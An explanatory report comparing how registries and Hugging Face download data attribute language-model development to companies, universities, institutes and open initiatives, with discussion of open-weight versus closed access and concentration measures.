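# Who builds foundation models: companies, universities, research institutes and open initiatives behind open and closed language models

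## The kinds of organisation that build language models, and what open and closed mean

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The main kind is the large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text, sometimes along with images or sound. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on such models. Companies build most of the famous ones, but universities, research institutes and volunteer projects also build them, and each group's share depends heavily on what one counts. Some developers let anyone download a finished model, while others keep it on their own computers and sell access.

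### Training a model and adapting one

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word, part of a word or single character) from the tokens before it. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) describe two difficulties that held back earlier language models. First, most sequences of even three or four words are rare, so reliable predictions need a huge amount of text. Second, a word may depend on another word many sentences back. The internet supplied the text, and the Transformer, a neural-network design that almost every current large language model uses, handled these long-range connections.

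A language model stores what it learns in its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that training gradually adjusts to improve the model's predictions. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, says an AI model consists of its architecture, its parameters (mainly the weights) and the code that runs it. The weights are the expensive part, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

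Training from scratch means that the developer starts without anybody else's weights. *Introducing Olmicro*, published in November 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, describes the process for a family of five small models. Ai2 first pretrained each model on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on its size. It then trained each one on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, and on another 100 billion to lengthen the passages that the model can handle at once. Pretraining the smallest model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The largest, with 2.7 billion, needs about a week on 16 such machines. Even the largest is small compared with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Most developers also post-train a pretrained model on examples of tasks such as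 answering questions before they offer it to the public.

Adapting an existing model skips most of this. Researchers at Princeton University made Llemma, a model for mathematics, by taking the published weights of Meta's LLaMA 2 and continuing the training on a collection of mathematical texts. *Position* (Xu, Ding and Bu, 2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, cites Llemma as an example of what a team can do at a much lower cost than training from scratch. LLaMA 2 is the base model and Llemma is a derivative. People also make derivatives by merging models, or by compressing one so that it runs on a smaller computer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "intermediaries" for groups that specialise in compressing and repackaging other developers' models.

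A count of models can therefore include both models that took months to train on thousands of chips and compressed copies of existing models that took an afternoon to make. The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. Xu and colleagues list OpenLLaMA, from the University of California, Berkeley, among the fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, although its developers trained it from scratch to reproduce LLaMA under a freer licence.

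### From unreleased to open-source

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. A simpler scale of four levels is enough to follow who builds which models.

An unreleased model is one that only its developer can use. Google described PaLM in a paper in April 2022 but kept it unreleased for most of the following year. Outsiders can rarely say much about today's unreleased models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares only publicly available models and warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

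At the next level of access, the developer keeps the weights but lets customers use the model through an app or an API, which allows their own software to send requests to the developer's computers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a current example. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks the model first of 74 on the firm's main index and lists its price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Both unreleased and API-only models are closed models.

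An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download. The strongest at present is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Others can now run it on their own machines, which helps when the developer runs short of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its capacity within three days. A model can also change from closed to open. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's API, with the weights promised by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The model was still closed on 1 November, but Moonshot released the weights by the promised date.

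The most open kind of model is the open-source model. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Ai2 published all of this for Olmicro, along with the training data and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments of training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that this definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had no obvious reason to understate how open these releases are.

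Sources define "open" and "open source" differently, which affects the statistics. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that "open source" in AI mainly means open weights, and Xu and colleagues use the term in much the same way. RedMonk (2026), a firm of software analysts, considers only the licence. It calls a model "fully open" if the licence is a recognised open-source one, such as MIT or Apache, and "open weight" if the licence restricts use. The Open Source Initiative also requires information about the training data, but it accepts a full description of data that the developer cannot share, such as private medical records. DeepSeek-R1 has an MIT licence and undisclosed training data, so it is fully open by RedMonk's rule but not open-source by the Initiative's. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*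 (2023) is stricter than both and reserves "fully open" for models whose training data are public. The useful distinction is between weights alone, which let people run and modify a model, and weights with code and data information, which also let them study how it was made and rebuild it.

The terms "open" and "closed" also describe models better than developers, because one developer can have both kinds. Google releases the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini. Of the 23 developers that Stoltz and colleagues tabulate, 21 have at least some downloadable weights, including OpenAI and Google.

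### Four sectors, and the developers that fit none of them neatly

Xu and colleagues sort developers into companies, universities, research institutes and open initiatives. Companies include Anthropic, and universities include Stanford, which made the Alpaca model in 2023 by fine-tuning LLaMA. A research institute, in this scheme, is a government-funded or non-profit research body outside the universities, such as Ai2. An open initiative is a project that volunteers or a consortium run across organisations, such as BigScience, the international collaboration that trained BLOOM in 2022.

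Many developers are harder to classify. OpenAI began as a non-profit and announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it set up a for-profit arm. Stoltz and colleagues report that in late 2025 it became a for-profit public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent. If a list gives each developer one label, GPT-2 will appear as a company's model, although OpenAI was still a non-profit when it announced the model. EleutherAI began as a loose group of volunteers on a chat server and became a registered non-profit institute.

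Ownership also makes some developers hard to classify. DeepSeek is a company, but it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. The Falcon models come from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. The institute's parent body has also set up a company, AI71, to sell services that use Falcon.

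OpenLLaMA would ordinarily be called a university model, but that label leaves out Google and the company Stability AI, which supplied computing power for it. Labelling a model by company can also leave out other contributors. Stoltz and colleagues list BLOOM under Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models and that helped to organise BigScience, although hundreds of researchers from elsewhere took part and the training ran on a French public supercomputer. The Swiss national model Apertus could go under three headings, because universities and a public computing centre built it together as a consortium.

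No scheme eliminates these cases, and the schemes differ from one another. Longpre and colleagues have separate categories for online communities and for individual users, who do not fit any of the four sectors. Percentages for "companies" are roughly comparable between the two schemes, but those for other groups are not.

### Who has led, and how they released their models

The early leaders released their models' weights publicly. Google published BERT in 2018 and T5 in 2019. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version and ending with the full model in November. This changed in June 2020, when OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API. Other large companies also kept their biggest models closed, including Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG and Google's PaLM, which each had more than 500 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues describe the open side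 of the field as relatively obscure in these years.

Meta changed that in February 2023 with LLaMA. At first it gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but they leaked within days, and by the end of March university groups had fine-tuned LLaMA into Alpaca and Vicuna. Mistral in France and Alibaba in China later published their own weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis based on 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. Raschka's figures, however, show a smaller gap in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched a score that a closed model had first reached 71 days earlier. By the same measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

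In late 2026 the strongest public models are closed and American, and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese. On 3 December, Raschka found Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The size of the gap depends on the test, however. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by three points on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index. A few days later the firm introduced a new version that gives 60 per cent of the weight to evaluations with private questions or answers, and the gap grew to 12 points. Private tests may well be part of the reason, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen. The 17-benchmark analysis found the same pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4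 to 6 months behind on public ones.

### What to count, and how to measure concentration

One can count organisations, models, authors or downloads. Llemma adds one university, Princeton, to a count of organisations, and a second Princeton model would add nothing. In a count of models, Llemma and GPT-4 count as one model each. Counting authors spreads the credit more widely, because Llemma's paper has nine, from several institutions besides Princeton. But that method requires a paper, and Xu and colleagues could find one for only 134 of the 201 models they studied.

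Downloads come closest to measuring use, but only for open models, since nobody can download a closed one. A download of Llemma could be credited to Princeton or to Meta, whose base model it contains. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and use each for different purposes. Such choices help explain why companies make up 62 of the 115 developers in Xu and colleagues' data but account for 37 per cent of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' figures for 2025, which also cover image and sound models.

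To measure how far a few developers dominate, Longpre and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard tool of competition economics. One takes each developer's share as a fraction, squares it and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three developers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all downloads, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A single developer with all the downloads would give 1, and a hundred equal developers would give 0.01. Economists often square percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.38 into 3,800 on a scale that ends at 10,000. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the leader here has half of the downloads but contributes about two thirds of the index.

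The index also depends on which developer is credited with each download. Suppose the developer with 20 per cent only adapts the leader's models. If its downloads are credited to the leader as the maker of the base models, the shares become 70 and 30 per cent. The index then rises to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, even though the downloads are the same.

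## Counts of developers and models in registries

Companies make up 54 per cent of the developers that Xu and colleagues counted, but they produced 92 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025 in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Both figures come from registries, which are regularly updated lists of models that record each model's developer and how people can access it. The figures differ partly because Xu and colleagues counted organisations and Stanford HAI counted models. The rest of the gap comes from differences in the periods covered and the rules for including a model.

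### Ecosystem Graphs

Xu and colleagues took their models from Ecosystem Graphs, a registry that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models opened in March 2023. It lists datasets, models and applications, and records how they depend on one another. Microsoft's Bing search engine, for example, depends on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), the paper that introduced the registry, counted 128 models. A later version of the paper (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024) counted 359 models, 112 datasets and 97 applications, from 117 organisations in all.

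The maintainers check the preprint server arXiv for new papers every day and follow known developers' blogs, social media accounts and press coverage. Hugging Face alone already held more than 150,000 models, so they do not try to list everything. They include a model if it is socially prominent, has an unusually large impact, or represents a type the registry would otherwise lack, such as music models. Bommasani and colleagues concede that prominence is an especially subjective test, and they are generally willing to add models on request. South Korean government representatives, for instance, contacted them to help add Korean models that Western English-language media had not covered.

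This registry normally gives a family of models a single entry, so Llama 3 counts once although Meta released it in several sizes. This lowers the totals of companies that release many sizes. The registry can also list a subsidiary separately from its owner, which raises the number of companies. For example, it lists the coding assistant Copilot under GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft.

Keeping the registry up to date was already difficult in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues did most of the work themselves, and in one week that May developers released more than 50 models, datasets and applications. The researchers expected their own work to fall increasingly short and hoped that volunteers, and eventually the developers, would take over some of it. Xu and colleagues used the April 2024 version of the registry, which predates DeepSeek-R1 and most of the other Chinese models that now lead among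 open-weight models.

### The 115 developers of 201 language models

Xu and colleagues went through every foundation model in the registry, using OpenAI's GPT-4o together with manual review, to separate the language models from those that generate images and other media. They found 201 language models, of which 147 (73 per cent) were open and 54 (27 per cent) were closed. The 201 models came from 115 organisations:

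- 62 companies (54 per cent)
- 29 universities (25 per cent)
- 12 research institutes (10 per cent)
- 12 open initiatives (10 per cent)

The paper gives no error rate for the sorting by GPT-4o and does not explain how the team assigned organisations to the four groups. Many developers fit no group neatly, so someone else could reasonably get slightly different numbers. If five of the 62 companies were moved to other groups, for example, the company share would fall from 54 to just under 50 per cent.

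The total of 115 is a little puzzling, because Bommasani and colleagues counted only 117 organisations in the whole registry, including those that had contributed only a dataset, an image model or an application. It seems unlikely that all but two of them had built a language model. Xu and colleagues may have counted each member of a joint project separately, though this is not clear from either paper. Doing so would add organisations, particularly universities that took part in someone else's model.

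Xu and colleagues also found that the number of closed models grew linearly from 2019 to 2024, while the number of open models grew exponentially. Much of the increase in open models came from fine-tuned versions of existing models. The number of closed models was growing faster until Meta released LLaMA in 2023.

Yearly figures from the same registry, published in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), fit this description. They cover foundation models of every kind. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of new open models rose from 32 to 98, while the number of other new models rose from 40 to 51. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority used the registry for a report in September 2023 and found that 42 per cent of the models then listed had open weights.

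"Exponential" is a strong word for this evidence, because Xu and colleagues report no statistical fit and most of the rise took place in little more than a year. The registry may also exaggerate the rise. From March 2023 its maintainers could record models as they came out, but they had to look back for earlier ones, and an obscure open model from 2020 is easier to miss than GPT-3. The evidence that open models multiplied after LLaMA is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth curve.

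### How many open models come from companies

Xu and colleagues report how many models are open and how many developers are companies, but they print no table that combines the two. Readers therefore can't tell from these counts whether the 147 open models came mainly from companies or from other developers.

In the 2024 AI Index, Stanford HAI counted 149 foundation models in Ecosystem Graphs for 2023. Companies made 108 of them, universities 28, companies and universities together 9, and governments 4. Ninety-eight of the models were open, 23 offered limited access, often through an API, and 28 were available only to their developers.

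Stanford HAI does not combine sector and access either, but its counts can be used to calculate a minimum for companies' share of open models. Companies working alone made 108 models, and everyone else made 41. Even if all 41 were open, the remaining 57 open models must have come from companies. Companies therefore made at least 58 per cent of the open models of 2023, and at least 53 per cent of their own models were open. Both percentages are higher if any of the other 41 models were closed. Because these figures include image and sound models as well as language models, they do not exactly fill the gap in Xu and colleagues' data.

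*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), an economics paper that uses the same registry, gives more detail on individual developers. Most of the ten leading developers had released both open and closed models. OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic kept theirs mainly closed, Meta published more of its models, and Google published smaller ones but kept its largest closed. In a regression on the models that had scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, for-profit developers were 14 to 18 per cent less likely than others to publish a model's weights. The biggest technology companies, however, were 20 per cent more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, other things being equal.

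Universities and non-profits seem more inclined than companies to publish the models they make, but companies make so many more that most open models are still theirs. Habibi's estimates are based on models with MMLU scores, which leaves out many small or specialised ones, so they provide little information about the typical derivative model made by a university.

### Epoch AI's list of notable models

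The 92 per cent figure comes from a different registry, kept by the research institute Epoch AI. *Data on AI Models* (2025), by Epoch AI, describes it as a resource for research on trends in the history and future of AI. It covers every kind of machine learning model, including systems that play games or forecast the weather. The entries go back to the 1950s and numbered more than 3,700 in late November 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, which charts these data. Epoch AI marks 1,128 of 3,731 entries, about 30 per cent, as notable.

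To enter the database at all, a model must have reliable documentation, must learn from data, and must actually have been trained. Epoch AI then counts it as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
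- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- a judgement by Epoch's staff that the model is as notable as those that meet the other criteria

Epoch recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions in total from three or more research groups, or is a key result of a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch gives *Scaling scaling laws with board games* as an example of work that does not qualify. The paper uses small models to study how performance changes with size, not to improve on earlier results. Much university research may be valuable but similarly uses models that were not meant to achieve the best results.

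Stanford HAI's 2026 figures use Epoch's list as it stood on 12 February 2026. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 87 came from companies, five from companies and universities together, one from a university and two from other developers. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Together they account for about 44 per cent of the total, if no model belongs to more than one of them. Anthropic followed with seven and xAI with five.

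### How the criteria favour companies

A company can meet the cost criterion by spending enough on a model, even if the model doesn't perform especially well or have many users. Few universities can qualify this way, and the threshold rises with the industry's spending. Stanford HAI estimated in 2024 that Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million. If that were the most expensive model, the threshold would be 1% of its cost, or about $1.9 million, and a university model that cost $1.5 million would not qualify on cost.

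The criterion of a million monthly users also favors companies, since they usually have apps and customers. A university model is more likely to qualify through citations or benchmark results. A model released in 2025 had little more than a year to gather 5,000 citations before Stanford HAI took its snapshot, so some university models from that year may join the list later.

These advantages are unlikely to fully explain a ratio of 87 to one. If 44 of the 87 company models were on the list only because they were expensive, companies would still have made 43 of the remaining 51 models, or 84 per cent, without them. Epoch AI also has a cost estimate for only 225 of its 3,731 models. Its staff can infer that some others were expensive from the computing power used in training, which the database gives for 1,429 models, but many of the company models probably qualify on other grounds as well.

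Epoch's way of finding models also gives companies an advantage. Its staff monitor the news, leading laboratories' releases and benchmark results. They aim to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. A university model released with little publicity in late 2025 could easily have been missing from Epoch's data in February 2026.

### The sector rule, and why Tsinghua appears four times

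Epoch AI assigns a model to a sector by its authors' affiliations. The model counts as industry if they work for private companies, as academia if they work at universities, and as a collaboration if at least 30 per cent come from each. For example, if a paper has 20 authors, most of them at a company, the model counts as industry with five university authors (25 per cent) and as a collaboration with six (30 per cent).

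It is not clear how strictly Epoch applies this rule. According to the same documentation, the sector is derived automatically from the database's list of organisations for each model, which does not give the number of authors from each organisation. About a quarter of the entries name no authors. When Our World in Data charts the data, it puts any combination of sectors with fewer than 20 notable models under "Other", so that label covers a mixture of cases rather than a single sector.

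The tally by organisation works differently because Epoch can list several organisations for one model, including a university that supplied only a few of its authors. In Stanford HAI's tally for 2025, Tsinghua University has four models, the University of Illinois has three, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University and a Shenzhen institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong have one each. That makes nine credits for universities, although only one model counts as academic and five as collaborations.

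Tsinghua can have made at most one of its four models without a partner from another sector. At least three must therefore count as collaborations, company models or "other". These were most probably joint work with companies, though some may have had too few Tsinghua authors to reach the 30 per cent threshold. The sector figures thus understate how often university researchers take part in notable models. The organisation tally can overstate a university's contribution, because it gives a university with two of 50 authors the same credit as one that did all the work.

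### The trend since 2003

According to the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, universities released most of the notable models until 2014, and companies have led since then. The 2026 edition, which charts 2003 to 2025, reports that the company share has grown steadily over the past decade.

The totals for individual organisations from 2014 to 2025 show how much universities contributed early in that period. Google leads with 191 models, followed by Meta with 86 and OpenAI with 59. Stanford and Tsinghua have 26 each and Carnegie Mellon University has 25, about twice as many as Anthropic's 13. Nine of the top 20 organisations are universities. In 2025, Anthropic made seven notable models, and neither Stanford nor Carnegie Mellon is among the 20 organisations listed for that year.

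Epoch AI's database may exaggerate how far universities dominated in the early years. Epoch describes its coverage before 2010 as quite sparse, with only 215 models of every kind. It found many of them in textbooks and reviews, which tend to discuss published academic research, so a company's unpublished system from 2005 would have had little chance of being included. The evidence for the later shift is better, because Epoch's coverage of language and vision models is most thorough from 2018 onwards.

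Epoch AI has also changed its criteria. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, required only 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. The current documentation requires 5,000, although one answer on Epoch AI's website still gives the lower number. The new rules make it easier for expensive models to qualify and harder for well-cited ones. Comparing figures across editions of the AI Index therefore mixes changes in the field with changes in the list's criteria.

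### How people can use the models

Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 45 (47 per cent) were available through an API but not for download. This was the most common form of access, and Stanford HAI finds that such releases have increased steadily since 2020. The next largest group had downloadable weights and no restrictions on use. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

At least 37 of the 45 API models must have come from companies alone, because everyone else together made only eight notable models that year. Anyone could also build a full table of sector by access from Epoch's data, which can be downloaded and is updated daily. Epoch gives the sector for 97 per cent of its models and the form of access for 77 per cent. But the table would cover the AI models that Epoch chose to record, not the 201 language models that Xu and colleagues studied.

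The two registries give different impressions of how common open models are. In Xu and colleagues' data, 73 per cent of the language models are open, largely because so many are existing models that small teams fine-tuned. Epoch's notable models include fewer of these derivatives, because a small team that adapts someone else's model for medicine or law rarely spends a million dollars or attracts a million users.

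### Reconciling 54 per cent with 92 per cent

Suppose one company makes ten models and ten universities make one each. The company is one of 11 developers (9 per cent) but has made ten of the 20 models (50 per cent). Counting developers shows how many kinds of organisation can build a model, and counting models shows who builds the most.

Some developers release many more models than others. Ecosystem Graphs lists 18 foundation models released by Google in 2023, 11 by Meta and nine by Microsoft. The University of California, Berkeley, released three, the most of any university. Xu and colleagues' count of organisations would include Google and Berkeley once each.

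| Source | What it counts | Companies | Universities | Others, including joint work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 115 developers of language models, to April 2024 | 62 (54%) | 29 (25%) | 24 (21%) |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | 149 foundation models of 2023, from Ecosystem Graphs | 108 (72%) | 28 (19%) | 13 (9%) |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 95 notable AI models of 2025, from Epoch AI | 87 (92%) | 1 (1%) | 7 (7%) |

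The first two rows of the table come from the same registry. The company share rises from 54 per cent when organisations are counted to 72 per cent when models are counted, although the two rows also cover different periods and kinds of model. A further gap of 20 percentage points between Ecosystem Graphs and Epoch's list remains to be explained.

Epoch's focus on notable models does not seem to explain this, judging by the figures for 2023. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 edition, Epoch's list for that year had 51 models from companies, 15 from universities and 21 made jointly by the two. Companies working alone made less than 60 per cent of these models, a smaller share than in Ecosystem Graphs for the same year, mainly because Epoch's list had many more joint models. With joint models included, the companies' shares are much closer, at about 83 per cent for Epoch and 79 per cent for Ecosystem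 Graphs.

Most of the remaining difference therefore arose between 2023 and 2025. University models on Epoch's list fell from 15 to one and joint models from 21 to five, while company models rose from 51 to 87. The new criteria probably contributed, and Epoch also keeps adding older models, so the numbers for a past year can change from one edition to the next. But the 2026 edition uses a single snapshot of the list for every year and still shows steady growth in the company share, so at least part of the change is real.

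The similarity of the two registries for 2023 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI found some of its models through Ecosystem Graphs. A model that Stanford's maintainers missed was therefore somewhat more likely to be missing from Epoch's list too. Both registries also rely heavily on English-language sources, or at least on what is easy to find from the United States and Britain. Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that Ecosystem Graphs might undercount models from China and South Korea. Any such gap also affects the sector shares, but the direction is hard to tell because Chinese universities and companies both build many models.

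### Models missing from both registries

A registry can list a model that nobody outside the developer may use, such as Google's PaLM in 2022, as long as the developer has described it. Epoch labels such models "unreleased", and Stanford HAI's 2024 edition labels them "no access". Neither registry can include a model that a laboratory trains, uses internally and never mentions in public.

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for things that must exist but about which nothing is public, such as the datasets behind GPT-4. Nothing is public about undisclosed models either, so their number is unknown. Companies probably own most of them, since they have the most computing power and the strongest commercial reasons for secrecy. If so, companies' share of all large models is even higher than the registries show.

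The registries include only a tiny fraction of the vast number of small adapted models that individuals, student groups and hobbyists have put on Hugging Face. Counting them all would probably reduce the company share sharply, but the new share would be a poor measure of who can train a large model from scratch.

Neither registry weights models by usage. Epoch uses monthly user numbers to decide whether a model is notable, but it then counts a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users the same as a model known only to specialists.

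## Downloads and derivatives of open models

Downloads give some idea of how much people use each open model, which the registries do not show. Nearly all the figures come from the Hugging Face Hub. According to Longpre and colleagues, companies received only 37 per cent of downloads there in 2025. But four companies received at least 80 per cent of downloads of the best-known open language models. The two figures differ mainly because they cover different kinds of models and treat modified copies differently.

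### Counting downloads

Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Raw counts are a poor measure of how much people use a model because software generates much of the traffic. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model in its automatic tests, although few people use that model.

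To reduce this problem, the researchers counted at most one download per user per model per day. They dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the Hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4 per cent of the downloads. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For most results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because old models attract a lot of automatic traffic.

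The daily limit seems to matter a great deal. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026). That is about 70 per cent of what Longpre and colleagues counted for all 851,000 models over five years. It is an embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers that search software can compare, and it doesn't write text.

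The one-year rule leaves out downloads of old models that people still use. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models in the summer report date from 2022, and none from 2026. Longpre and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the rule and with a six-month limit. Without the rule, old models such as BERT took a much larger share of recent downloads. With the six-month limit, the main trends were the same but sharper. The direction of the trends is thus fairly reliable, but the exact percentages depend on the rule.

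### Companies' falling share

To find out who made the models, trained annotators examined the 200 most downloaded models of each week. Because many models stayed on the list for months, the sample contains only 2,875 models over 265 weeks, which account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. (Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes the same 49.6 per cent to just 200 models, apparently by mistake.) The table shows each group's percentage of downloads within this sample.

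| Type of developer | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Individual users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Non-profits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Online communities | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |

Individual users gained most of the share that companies lost. Universities' share stayed at about 9 per cent and non-profits' at about 5 per cent, so the decline of universities in Epoch's list of notable models does not appear here.

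The figures cover image, speech and embedding models as well as language models, which affects the trend. Three quarters of the companies' loss had happened by 2023. Over the same period, image generators rose from 0.3 to 27.9 per cent of downloads, following the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, while models that embed or classify text fell from 75.2 to 28.5 per cent. Thousands of people made small add-ons that let Stable Diffusion produce images in a particular artistic style and uploaded them under their own names.

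Much of the companies' fall therefore reflects a boom in amateur image-making and has little to do with who builds language models. Models that generate text made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025, and Longpre and colleagues don't break those downloads down by type of developer.

Companies accounted for about two thirds of downloads of American and Chinese models and 83 per cent of downloads of British ones. Downloads of German and French models were spread more evenly among companies, universities and non-profits.

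Longpre and colleagues have since revised the paper for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The percentages for each type of developer are unchanged. The researchers originally treated shares of downloads as "market power", but they now use the term "download-based usage share" and warn against reading downloads as a measure of commercial value.

### Who gets the credit for a copy

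The results can change completely depending on whether a download of a derivative is credited to its uploader or to the developer of the base model.

Suppose people download open models 1,000 times. Company A's upload gets 300 of the downloads and Company B's gets 250. A volunteer group that compresses models gets 350, with 200 for its copy of A's model and 150 for its copy of B's. A student's fine-tuned version of the group's copy of A's model gets the remaining 100.

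Crediting each download to the uploader gives the companies 55 per cent of downloads, the group 35 per cent and the student 10 per cent. The HHI, which measures concentration, is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.1225 + 0.01 = 0.285.

Now suppose each download counts towards the developer of the base model. The student's model is traced through the group's copy to Company A, which then has 300 + 200 + 100 = 600 downloads, while Company B has 250 + 150 = 400. The companies' share rises from 55 to 100 per cent and the HHI rises to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, although the downloads themselves are the same.

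The second calculation works only if uploaders say which model they started from. If the student forgets to, the 100 downloads are still counted as the student's and the companies have 90 per cent. Longpre and colleagues follow each chain back until they reach a model with no recorded parent. For a model with several parents, such as one made by merging two others, they use only the first parent listed.

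On Hugging Face, for example, a user called openfree uploaded korea-president-yoon, an image model built on FLUX.1-dev from the German company Black Forest Labs. Its 2,066 downloads count toward an individual with no recorded country if grouped by uploader, but toward Black Forest Labs if grouped by base model.

Chains like this one probably explain why Germany has 0.4 per cent of recent downloads in one of the paper's rankings but is prominent in a chart that passes credit back to the developers of the original models. The links can also be wrong. Other records on Hugging Face list a model from OpenGVLab, a Chinese developer, as the base of compressed copies of Google's Gemma 3, and so credit the copies to OpenGVLab.

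Downloads of a derivative can be credited to its uploader, which shows whose version people choose, or to the developer of the base model, which shows whose training they rely on. Longpre and colleagues don't say which method they used for the table of developer types. They probably credited the uploader, in which case some of the 38.7 per cent for individual users consists of modified versions of companies' models.

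This is unlikely to explain all of the shift. Even when Longpre and colleagues credit downloads of derivatives to the developer of the base model, developers outside the top 20 have more than half of recent downloads, up from about 20 per cent in the early years. Some of these downloads may still be of derivatives of larger developers' models, because many uploaders never name a base model.

### Intermediaries

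Between August 2024 and August 2025, the most popular developer of new models on the Hub was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 per cent of downloads. It mainly converts other developers' models into forms that are easier to run on a personal computer. Two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, had 5.4 and 2.6 per cent. DeepSeek was second overall with 9.6 per cent. The three intermediaries together had about 24 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen combined.

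Much of the intermediaries' work is quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely to save memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits it needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on many laptops, usually with some loss of quality. Intermediaries also convert models into the file formats that particular programs require.

The original developers leave most of this work to others. The AI Wire reports that the Hub has 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own machine. Qwen published only 54 of them. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, which publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub.

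Intermediaries have some influence, since most people with ordinary computers cannot run a model that nobody has converted. But they depend entirely on developers who can afford to train models and choose to publish them. Counting lmstudio-community as the leading developer of open models would be misleading, because it republishes models that others developed.

### Concentration among developers

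Longpre and colleagues find that downloads were highly concentrated in 2021, spread out until 2024 and began to concentrate again in 2025. They give HHI values for 2021 of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but the two are probably swapped. Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three largest developers, together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads in those years. Even if one of them had the entire 60 per cent, it would have added only 0.36 to the developer index.

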